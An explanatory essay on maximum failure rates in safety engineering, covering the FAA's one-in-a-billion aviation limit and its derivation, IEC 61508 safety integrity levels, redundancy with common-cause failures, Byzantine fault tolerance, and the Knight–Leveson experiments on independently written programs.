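# Maximum failure rates as a safety criterion, and how the size and duration of events affect them

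## What a maximum failure rate states and how the aviation figure was derived

A maximum failure rate is the highest frequency or probability of a stated failure that a specification allows, counted per hour, per use or per some other unit. Engineers and regulators set such limits for aircraft controls, shutdown systems in nuclear reactors and chemical plants, flood defences and electricity supply. The figure people quote most often comes from civil aviation. For each kind of technical failure that could bring down an airliner, the manufacturer has to show an average probability of no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

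*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, gives the current wording of that limit. The circular (AC 25.1309-1B) describes one acceptable way to comply with section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes, and it has no legal force of its own. One in a billion is a much narrower statement than a promise about the safety of flying, and its meaning depends on what counts as a failure, what goes into the denominator and how bad one event can be.

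### Failure, exposure and harm

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended, such as a display going dark or showing the wrong altitude. A slip by a pilot, mechanic or designer is an error, which may cause failures but does not count as one. The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to a failure condition, which is a state of the aeroplane that results from one or more failures or errors and affects the aircraft or the people in or near it. For example, the loss of all altitude information on approach in cloud is a failure condition, and a cracked sensor is a failure that may be one of several contributors to it. The assessment includes weather and other outside events, but the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage, so the limit does not cover deliberate attack.

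Exposure is the quantity of use in the denominator of a failure rate, such as flight hours, demands on a safety valve, reactor-years or requests to a server. (The FAA uses "exposure time" more narrowly, for the interval during which an item could be broken without anyone knowing.) The extent of an event is the area or number of units it affects, together with how long it lasts. Extent and exposure often have the same units. For example, a thousand aircraft flying for a year count as exposure, while a thousand aircraft grounded for a year by one fault are the extent of that event.

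Expected harm combines frequency with damage. Multiply the frequency of each possible event by the harm it does, then add up the products:

expected harm = f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + f₃h₃ + …

Suppose that one type of machine fails ten times a year, killing one worker each time, and that a dam fails once in a thousand years, killing 10,000 people. Both have an expected harm of ten deaths a year, but the machine's failure rate is 10,000 times the dam's. A maximum failure rate limits only f, the failure rate. It also limits the expected harm if something else limits h, the harm per failure. Standards usually try to limit h with severity classes, which are categories of harm such as "major" or "catastrophic", each with its own maximum failure rate.

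### Per hour, per demand, per mission

A failure limit is meaningful only with its unit of exposure, such as an hour, a demand or a mission. A limit of 10⁻³ failures per hour of continuous operation allows almost nine failures a year, since a year has 8,760 hours. A 10⁻³ probability of failure on demand, for a protective system that the plant calls on once a year, allows one failure in a thousand years. A 10⁻³ probability of failure per mission, with ten-hour missions flown back to back, allows one failure about every fourteen months. An engineer could summarise all three limits as "at most one in a thousand", but the first allows 8,760 times as many failures as the second.

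A rate per hour suits equipment that works all the time, such as a flight control computer. Probability of failure on demand suits equipment that sits idle until something goes wrong, such as a sprinkler or a relief valve. A probability per mission suits a task with a beginning and an end, like a rocket launch. Converting one form into another always takes an extra fact. For a mission it is the length. For a protective system it is the frequency of demands, because

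frequency of unprotected events = frequency of demands × probability of failure on demand.

Fires in aircraft cargo holds are an example of this conversion. The FAA accepts 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour as a standard figure for such fires. If every fire that burned unchecked were catastrophic, the fire protection could fail in about one fire in 35 and the rate of catastrophic fires would still be 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The one in 35 is a probability per fire; a probability of one in 35 per hour would mean that the equipment broke down about every day and a half. Where a system without a backup provides the protection, the FAA also requires any single failure that disables it to meet the limit for the "major" severity class, which is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

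IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It lists the two forms of limit in separate columns and has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times as strict as the one before.

| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction in low demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
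|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The per-hour figures are 10,000 times smaller than the per-demand figures because a year has roughly 10,000 hours, and the standard draws the line between low and high demand at one demand a year. A system that fails on one demand in ten, and faces one demand a year, lets through one event per decade, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is very close to the upper limit of SIL 1 in the last column. The two columns don't match at other demand frequencies.

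To choose a level, an analyst estimates how often the harmful event would happen without the safety system and compares that with a tolerable frequency. Suppose a vessel would burst from overpressure once in ten years, and the company tolerates one burst in 20,000 years. The shutdown system then has to cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000, so its probability of failure on demand can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in SIL 3. Only dangerous failures count in the table, so a needless shutdown is excluded even though it costs money. The level applies to a complete safety function with defined dangerous failures, so a manufacturer's claim to sell a "SIL 3 heat exchanger" has no definite meaning. IEC 61508 also has separate requirements for the development process, aimed at design faults, and a system has to satisfy both these and the numerical requirement.

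The strictest band in the table ends at 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is where the aviation limit begins.

### The chance of at least one failure

A rate becomes more tangible when someone multiplies it by the exposure. Let λ be the failure rate per unit per hour, N the number of units and t the hours that each one runs. If the rate is constant, one unit gets through t hours without failure with probability exp(−λt). If the failures are also independent, the probabilities for N units multiply, and all of them survive with probability exp(−λNt). The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

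P = 1 − exp(−λ × N × t)

The product λNt is the expected number of failures. While it is much smaller than one, P is nearly equal to it.

A pump controller with a rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour is at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Someone who runs one controller for a year can expect 0.00876 failures and has a 0.9 per cent chance of at least one. A water company that runs a thousand of them can expect 8.76 failures in the same year and has a 99.98 per cent chance of at least one, even though each controller meets the same specification.

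The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant and that failures are independent. A constant rate describes equipment after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in, so the FAA asks manufacturers for failure rates from that period. The independence assumption is more fragile. If a single cause can stop many controllers together, the average is still 8.76, but the failures are clustered. The chance of at least one failure in a given year is then lower than the formula gives, and the events are larger.

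### How Concorde led to one in a billion

Early aircraft designers assumed that any single part might fail on any flight and designed the aircraft to survive that failure, without using failure probabilities. As aircraft acquired more functions whose loss would be fatal, and more complicated systems to perform them, it became hard to judge by inspection whether a design was safe enough. The FAA gives this as its reason for introducing numerical probabilities for system failures in 1982, and traces the numbers to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s.

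According to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority took the probability of a severe accident to be on the order of one per million flight hours (10⁻⁶). It roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of those accidents, which gives 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Turning this observed rate into a requirement was a judgement about fairness to future passengers. The older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, argues that it seems reasonable not to allow serious accidents from system failures a higher probability in new designs than in existing aircraft. The target was therefore parity with the existing fleet, and it was not based on how many deaths a year the public would accept.

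A target of 10⁻⁷ for all system failures together has a practical defect, which the European text also points out: no one can tell whether an aeroplane meets it until someone has analysed every system numerically and added up the results. The British authority found that task onerous when it certified Concorde. For its general airworthiness requirements it assumed instead that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and it gave each an equal share:

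10⁻⁶ severe accidents per flight hour × 0.1 from systems = 10⁻⁷

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each

This allotment lets separate teams check separate systems without waiting for one another. Its weak point is the assumption that an aeroplane has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. *AMJ25.1309 Change15* says the number was assumed "arbitrarily", and the FAA calls the hundred conditions "theoretical". An aeroplane with a thousand such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have system accidents at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, the rate the British authority estimated for severe accidents from all causes in the 1960s. With twenty, the rate would be a fifth of the target. The count also depends on how the analyst divides up failures, since splitting one condition into two doubles the probability allowed for it.

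Counting catastrophic conditions may have become harder. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanies the circular, the FAA observes that electronics and computer-mediated flight controls are far more integrated than when it wrote the basic criteria in 1970. One computer now contributes to several functions, and conditions that are tolerable separately can be catastrophic in combination. In the circular, the FAA tells manufacturers to look for such combinations, but it does not ask them to add up the probabilities of their catastrophic conditions and compare the sum with 10⁻⁷.

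The FAA nonetheless adopted the British approach in 1982, harmonised it with the European authorities later that decade, and kept the values in 2024. Its stated reason is that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That is decent evidence for the whole method, which also includes a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic and a good deal of engineering judgement. It provides little evidence about whether 10⁻⁹ would be enough alone, and the FAA does not claim that it would. The agency also denies that the values are accident-rate goals or expectations, although they were derived from accident rates.

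### The present wording

The 2024 circular has five severity classes, each with a likelihood described in words. All but the mildest also have a range for the average probability per flight hour, and the table gives the upper end of each range.

| Severity class | Typical effects | Likelihood in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
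| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress and possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

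For the minor class, the number is only a reference value, and manufacturers do not have to calculate anything. The maximum probability allowed for each more severe class is a hundred times lower than for the class below it.

The terms are also defined in words, by how often a condition is expected over the life of aircraft rather than per hour. A probable condition is expected to occur at least once in the life of each aeroplane. A remote condition probably won't occur in the life of any given aeroplane, but may occur several times among a number of them. An extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the life of all aeroplanes of the type. An extremely improbable condition is, in the FAA's phrase, "not anticipated to occur" at all in that time.

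For the two strictest terms, the FAA treats a calculated value of up to three times the limit as still "on the order of" the limit, so 3 × 10⁻⁹ can pass. It may accept higher values in individual cases. The FAA allows this margin because data on component failures are seldom precise enough to support a stricter cutoff. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient, however, if experience indicates that the condition can happen.

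The limit also covers less than the phrase "catastrophic failure" suggests. Section 25.1309 leaves airframe strength, basic handling and engine rotors that burst through their casings to other rules. It also excludes evacuation slides and emergency lighting, because an evacuation depends on too many circumstances for anyone to put a probability on it. The calculation includes no probability of human error, because the FAA does not consider such estimates feasible. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the analyst may assume that the crew responds correctly. The calculated figure therefore understates the risk where pilots form part of the defence.

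### Averaging over flight hours

"Average probability per flight hour" is a technical term. The FAA defines it as the number of times the condition is predicted to occur in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by their total operating hours. Nobody has those totals before the first aircraft enters service, so the manufacturer works from a typical flight, in four steps:

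1. Estimate the average flight: its duration, and the time it spends in taxi, take-off, climb, cruise, descent and landing.
2. Calculate the probability that the failure condition occurs on one such flight.
3. Average that probability over all the flights in the relevant period, since a hidden fault can make later flights riskier than earlier ones.
4. Divide by the average flight duration in hours.

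For a part that the crew or a mechanic checks before every flight, the second step uses the exposure formula again: P = 1 − exp(−(λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + …)), where λ₁ is the failure rate during the T₁ hours of the first phase, λ₂ is the rate during the T₂ hours of the second, and so on. For example, an actuator might have a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour during four hours of cruise and 10⁻⁵ per hour during one hour of climb, descent and landing. Its failure probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, or an average of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

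A slow leak of hydraulic fluid may be harmless on a flight of average length but critical on a long one. When the severity of a failure depends on flight length in this way, the FAA requires a better model than the mean flight. For aircraft that fly extended routes far from a diversion airport, the analyst has to use the maximum flight time with the longest diversion.

When a failure matters in only one phase of flight, people have disagreed about how many hours to divide its probability by. Suppose a condition can be dangerous only at touchdown and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, on an aircraft whose average flight lasts ten hours. Dividing by ten gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is well within the limit. The FAA forbids this because it would average the risk of a landing over hours of cruise. It tells manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour instead, which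 gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and exceeds the limit even with the tolerance factor of three.

*Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, on the mathematics website MathPages, considers this a misunderstanding. It explains the division by flight length as a way to hold short-haul and long-haul aircraft to the same number of deaths per passenger-mile. If c is the chance of a catastrophe per flight, τ the flight length in hours and V the speed, deaths per passenger-mile are proportional to c/(τV). Large jets all cruise at around 500 miles an hour, so regulating c/τ regulates deaths per mile, whenever in the flight the danger occurs. The algebra is right, but it does not show that the FAA is wrong, because the two rules limit different things. For a ten-hour flight, dividing by ten controls the risk per mile travelled, while dividing by one controls the risk per landing. A passenger who cares about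 surviving the trip has some reason to prefer the FAA's version. The two rules coincide on one-hour flights and differ tenfold on ten-hour flights.

The treatment of hidden failures is more seriously flawed. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the FAA rewrote the third step late in the process and left a formula that no one can calculate. The printed text supports this. For a part whose condition is unknown at the start of a flight, the formula takes the probability that the part has failed by the end of one unspecified flight and divides it by the number of flights. An average would require the sum of these probabilities over all the flights.

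The difference can be large. Suppose a backup unit fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour on an aircraft that makes two-hour flights, and is inspected only every thousand flights. The chance that the unit has failed rises from 2 × 10⁻⁶ on the first flight to 2 × 10⁻³ on the last. The average is about 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. If we take the flight that the printed formula leaves unspecified to be the last one, the formula gives 10⁻⁶, which is about 500 times lower.

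The slip reflects a real ambiguity about what to count. MathPages gives the example of a hidden fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet and leaves the aircraft one further failure from disaster. If mechanics find it after ten flights, the fleet makes 70 flights in that state. If they look only every 10,000 flights, it makes 70,000. The fault arises equally often in both cases, but the danger is a thousand times greater in the second. A 2024 FAA rule addresses the underlying problem by requiring manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The FAA concedes that the earlier regulations did not prevent the certification of an aeroplane with such a weakness.

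### The definition tested on a fleet

For a single catastrophic condition, the words "not anticipated" agree fairly well with the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If a successful aircraft type has 5,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 300 million flight hours. A condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.3 times over those hours, and the exposure formula gives a 26 per cent chance of at least one occurrence. Most people would accept "not anticipated" as a description of an event with that probability.

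The verbal definition and the numerical limit agree less well when a condition's rate is at the top of the permitted range or when the fleet is large. A condition that passes at 3 × 10⁻⁹, using the permitted factor of three, has an expected 0.9 occurrences and a 59 per cent chance of happening at least once. At 60,000 hours per aircraft, a type with about 16,700 aeroplanes would have one expected occurrence of each condition at 10⁻⁹. The verbal definition therefore becomes stricter as the fleet grows, while the numerical limit stays the same.

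If all hundred assumed conditions are at their limits, the expected number of catastrophic events in the same fleet of 5,000 is 30, and the chance of having none is about one in ten trillion. The odds are still three to one against any particular condition occurring. The definition of "extremely improbable" applies to one failure condition at a time, but a reader who hears that catastrophic failures are "extremely improbable" is unlikely to have 30 of them in mind. Thirty is an upper limit, since real conditions may be well below theirs. The British derivation was also meant to permit this number. At the accident rate of the 1960s, a fleet with this much flying would have had 300 severe accidents, 30 of them caused by its systems.

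The FAA says it intends that an extremely improbable condition should never occur on any large aeroplane covered by the standard. But it certifies one type at a time, so in practice each manufacturer answers only for its own fleet. Across ten types of this size, the expected number of occurrences would be three for each condition at its limit, and 300 for all hundred conditions together.

A person on board faces the same risk whether the fleet numbers fifty aircraft or fifty thousand. If all hundred conditions are at the limit and every such failure kills everyone on board, someone who spends 1,000 hours of their life in aircraft has a one in 10,000 risk of dying through a system failure. A rate per hour of use determines the risk to the individual user, but the number of disasters that a society sees also depends on the total hours of use.

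### Where the severity scale stops

The catastrophic class begins at two deaths because the FAA reads "multiple fatalities" in a safety assessment as two or more. Catastrophic failures usually involve the loss of the aeroplane. The class has no upper end, so the same maximum failure rate applies to a failure that kills two people and one that kills everyone aboard a full wide-body jet. The size of the aircraft limits the resulting error, since an aeroplane holds at most a few hundred people, but the failure rate itself puts no limit on the harm from a single event.

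The ceiling works when aircraft fail one at a time. If the British authority had extended its scale by one more step in severity, with another factor of a hundred, an event that destroyed many aircraft at once would have had a limit of 10⁻¹¹. There is no such class, and the method of calculation has no obvious place for one because it is based on the average flight of a single aeroplane. If one faulty software update could bring down a hundred aircraft on the same afternoon, an analyst who counts this as one occurrence of a catastrophic condition may allow it at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The expected harm is then a hundred times that of an ordinary catastrophic condition at the same limit. Counting it as a hundred occurrences keeps the expected harm unchanged. For the fleet of 5,000 aircraft, the 0.3 expected losses could then mean either a 26 per cent chance of losing at least one aeroplane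 from separate failures or a 0.3 per cent chance of losing a hundred in a day.

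## Building a system that meets the limit from parts that fail more often

Single valves, sensors and computers usually fail far more often than the strictest limits allow. Designers therefore divide the system's limit among its subsystems, then add backups, tests and repairs to each subsystem until its failure rate is within its share. The calculations are short, but the lowest failure rates they produce depend on assuming that failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the probability of another.

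### Dividing the limit

The shutdown system of the pressure vessel from the previous section may fail on at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands. A sensor has to detect the overpressure, a logic unit has to react, and a valve has to cut off the feed. If any of the three fails, the system fails, so its probability of failure on demand is at most the sum of theirs. A designer might allot 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the sensor, 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the logic unit and 3 × 10⁻⁴ to the valve. No formula determines this split, but it is sensible to give the largest share to the part that is hardest to improve. Here that is the valve, which sits still for months and may stick.

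The sum is an upper bound even when the failures are not independent. If one power cut disables both the sensor and the valve, the system fails only once, so the true probability is below the sum. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the same bound to AI agents, meaning software in which a language model plans and carries out actions. They propose three layers of checks, on the plan, on the agent's surroundings and on its physical movements. If the layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, whether or not they are independent. Three layers at 0.99 give at least 0.97.

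Bensalem and colleagues also warn that layers built on the same language model could fail together, which they say only makes their bounds pessimistic. That is right when every layer must work. But with backups, where one working part is enough, shared failures make the system fail more often than it would if the parts failed independently, often by a factor of ten or more.

### Two valves and a yearly test

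Suppose the valve fails at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 114 years. A stuck valve looks the same as a working one until someone tries to close it, so a technician tests it once a year and repairs it if necessary. Right after the test the valve works. After t hours the probability that it has stuck is about λt, and it rises to 8.8 × 10⁻³ by the end of the test interval T of 8,760 hours. An overpressure can come at any time of year, so the probability of failure on demand is the average over the interval:

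one valve: λT ÷ 2 = 4.4 × 10⁻³

This is about fifteen times the valve's share. The designer can add a second valve in the same pipe, so that either one can stop the flow. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have stuck after t hours is (λt)², and the average over the year is

independent pair: (λT)² ÷ 3 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

The divisor is three, rather than the four that squaring the single-valve average would give, because both valves are most likely to be stuck at the same time of year, just before the test. Testing them six months apart would lower the result to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

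In practice, two valves of the same make in the same pipe have a good deal in common. Dirt in the fluid can jam both, and a technician who reassembles one wrongly may do the same to the other. These are common-cause failures, in which one shared cause disables several parts (or, where many plants use the same valve, parts at many sites). The common-cause fraction β is the share of a valve's failures that have such a cause. The second valve gives no protection against them, so they follow the formula for one valve:

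pair with shared causes: βλT ÷ 2 + ((1 − β)λT)² ÷ 3

With β at 5 per cent, the first term is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the second is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. About nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the one failure in twenty that both valves share.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Band in IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| One valve, yearly test | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
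| Independent pair, yearly test | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |
| Pair, β = 5%, yearly test | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Pair, β = 10%, yearly test | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Three valves, β = 5%, yearly test | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Pair, β = 5%, monthly test | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |

The shared term dominates because it is proportional to λT, while the independent term is proportional to (λT)². Since λT is below one in a hundred, squaring it makes it more than a hundred times smaller. In this example the two terms are equal when β is about 0.6 per cent, or one failure in 170, and that fraction is even smaller for more reliable valves. Adding a third valve barely helps, because the shared causes disable it too.

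Monthly tests cut the shared term by a factor of twelve, provided that they reveal the fault. A valve may close against the mild pressure of a test and still jam in a real emergency. Testing can also leave the plant unprotected. If the technician takes both valves out of service for two hours a year while the plant keeps running, that adds 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, as much as all the shared failures together. Twelve such tests a year would add 2.7 × 10⁻³ and undo most of the benefit of the second valve, so it is much better to test one valve at a time.

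The pair meets its allotted 3 × 10⁻⁴ if β is 5 per cent, but not if it is 10 per cent. β is also the hardest number for the operator to check. At 5 per cent, one pair of valves would have a shared failure about once in 2,300 years, so a plant's own records are unlikely to contain one.

### Hidden failures and repair time

Two independent units fail together much less often when someone notices each failure immediately. If an alarm reports each failure and repair takes R hours, both units are out of action only when the second fails during the repair of the first. This happens at a rate of 2λ²R, or 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour with the same λ and a 24-hour repair. With hidden failures and a yearly test, the pair fails at an average rate of λ²T, or 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is about 180 times as often. Both figures leave out failures of both units from a common cause.

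The FAA says a manufacturer should first try to eliminate dangerous hidden failures with monitoring and warnings. For the failures that remain, it prefers automatic checks or checks by the pilots to maintenance at long intervals. It considers a hidden failure adequately limited if its rate multiplied by the time it can go unnoticed is at most 1/1000. A backup unit that fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour would therefore need a check at least every 1,000 flight hours.

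When a catastrophe takes two failures, one of them hidden, a manufacturer can use the 1/1000 criterion to divide the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour between them. If the hidden failure is present with a probability of 1/1000, the other may occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, because the product is 10⁻⁹. If the other failure occurs ten times as often, at 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the probability of the hidden failure has to be ten times lower. The FAA allows exceptions to the 1/1000 criterion where meeting it would require mechanics to do complicated work on the flight line, since an extra inspection can introduce a fault as well as find one.

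### A limit on the number of failures

Computer engineers often specify instead that a system must work correctly as long as no more than f of its n parts are faulty. They can't work out f from a failure rate alone, or use f alone to work out how often more than f parts will be faulty at once.

Byzantine agreement is the classic example. Several computers have to agree on one command, although some of them may be faulty in the worst possible way, sending different values to different recipients. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that tolerating f faulty computers requires at least 3f + 1 computers in total, unless messages carry signatures that a faulty computer cannot forge. Without such signatures, it takes four computers to tolerate one faulty one.

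To see why three computers are too few, suppose that A sends a command to B and C. B receives "open" from A, but C reports to B that A sent "close". Either A is faulty and sent two different commands, or C is faulty and passed on the wrong one. B receives the same messages in both cases. If the rule is to follow A whenever the reports conflict, B acts correctly when C is faulty. But when A is faulty, B and C both follow it, so two healthy computers carry out opposite commands.

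Adding a fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D send one another the values they received from A, and each takes the majority of the three values. If A works correctly, at most one of the other computers is faulty, so the majority value is A's command. If A is faulty, the other three work correctly and hold the same three values, so they all reach the same result.

Up to f faults, the guarantee is complete and no probabilities enter into it. Above f there is no guarantee at all. With two faulty computers out of four, the two healthy ones might still agree by luck, or they might carry out opposite commands. An engineer who needs a failure rate must therefore estimate how often more than f computers will be faulty together. If each fails with probability p before the next repair, and the failures are independent, the binomial formula for four computers gives

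P(more than one faulty) = 6p²(1 − p)² + 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

For p = 10⁻⁴ the result is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, which covers the six possible pairs among four computers. If repairs are ten hours apart, the rate is 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would exceed the aviation limit even with the FAA's tolerance factor of three.

Adding a fifth computer raises the probability of system failure to 10⁻⁷, because five computers still tolerate only one fault but contain ten pairs that could fail. The probability does not fall below that for four computers until there are seven, which tolerate two faults and have a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of suffering more. As with the valves, common causes invalidate this calculation. If only 1 per cent of each computer's failures also affect all the others, the probability of a shared failure is 10⁻⁶, about seventeen times the 6 ×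 10⁻⁸ calculated for four independent computers.

### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Civil aviation uses both kinds of limit. Besides the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the FAA requires designers to assume that any one element, component or connection fails during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to show that the result is not catastrophic. In the terms of the previous example, f is at least one. Even if a manufacturer calculates that a bolt will break once in a trillion hours, it must still design the aeroplane so that losing the bolt is not catastrophic.

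The rule is useful even when a part's calculated failure rate, such as once in a trillion hours, easily meets the numerical limit, because the calculation may be wrong. The FAA considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, because both the data and the method are uncertain. It also notes that the usual part-by-part analysis tends to identify only the dominant ways a component fails. The calculation can therefore omit a more obscure failure, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor.

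Suppose a manufacturer calculates a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for a single critical part but has overlooked a type of failure that occurs at 10⁻⁶ per hour. Without a backup, the failure rate is a thousand times the limit. With an independent backup that is unavailable one time in 10,000, the combined rate is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The rule therefore protects against errors in the analysis, which calculating a probability cannot do.

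The rule against catastrophic single failures has narrow exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but the FAA forbids using probabilities to argue this. The agency may also accept a single failure that is catastrophic only in extremely remote operating or weather conditions.

The rule is demanding because the FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. The loss of three hydraulic lines that pass through the same compartment counts as a single failure if a local fire can cut them all. The FAA's examples of common causes include leaking fluids, excessive voltage, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. Separation and shielding protect against many of the physical causes, but not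 all. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment is described next, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system.

Design faults are harder to keep independent, because every copy of a program contains the same ones. Three computers running identical software will give the same wrong answer to the same input, so a majority vote will accept it.

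### Programs written separately

One remedy is to have several teams write the program separately from the same specification, run all the versions together and choose the output by vote. This method, N-version programming, dates from the late 1970s. Its best-known advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, expected that independently written versions would be unlikely to produce similar errors at the same point. He also suggested that combining versions that had not been thoroughly tested could produce a highly reliable system at lower cost.

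*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the stronger assumption, made in many reliability calculations, that the versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a simplified missile-defence program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor, and it produced 241 yes-or-no results for each input. The students could not discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

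The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that the million inputs represented about twenty years of use. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the observed number. The difference was about a hundred standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

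About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong results in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities had common faults, so a shared teacher or classroom cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people make mistakes in the same places.

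Voting still helped. According to figures the researchers published later, a single program failed on average on 0.07 per cent of inputs, while a group of three failed on about 0.004 per cent, or about seventeen times less often. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about 0.0001 per cent, nearly forty times less often again. In terms of the valve example, the programs behaved roughly as if 6 per cent of their failures were shared.

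### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. They argued that it tested a casual classroom process rather than N-version programming as UCLA practised it. They also said that the problem was too small, with a six-page specification compared with 64 pages in a UCLA study, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In the UCLA study, only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

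Knight and Leveson answered their critics around the start of 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their most important point concerned the UCLA study, which had counted identical faults. A vote fails when several programs go wrong on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical, and some faults in the 27 programs looked unrelated but still caused joint failures. The UCLA papers reported no test of independence, so their results could not contradict the experiment. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) then studied the faults in detail and explained why different ones can cause failures on the same input.

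Knight and Leveson also defended the quality of the programs. The average failure rate of 0.0007 was lower than any published for the UCLA experiments, although they conceded that one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. The programs went through acceptance tests in addition to the programmers' own testing. Both problems were tiny by industrial standards, and the longer UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and data structures in detail, which left the teams less room to write different programs.

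Joseph's objection about voting is stronger than Knight and Leveson's reply suggests. He argued that a vote gives a wrong result only when a majority of the programs produce similar errors; if they fail in different ways, there is no majority and the system gives no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure. They are right about an aircraft that needs its controls all the time. But their original paper describes a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs control the signals, and any disagreement turns the lights red. A disagreement delays trains without endangering anyone, and the dangerous case is a shared error that leaves both programs in agreement. Counting all joint failures therefore overstates the danger in a system that is safe when its programs disagree.

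The best evidence on the main question is a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one used at UCLA. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, including both Knight and his critic Kelly, published the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). These results also contradicted the assumption of independence. According to the reply, the failure rate fell from 0.006 for one program to 0.0002 for three, a factor of thirty. All these experiments used small programs, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that their own result might not extend to other applications. But anyone who multiplies the failure probabilities of separately written programs now has to justify doing so. That is hard at the level of 10⁻⁹, where no experiment can justify the assumption of independence, according to Butler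 and Finelli in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

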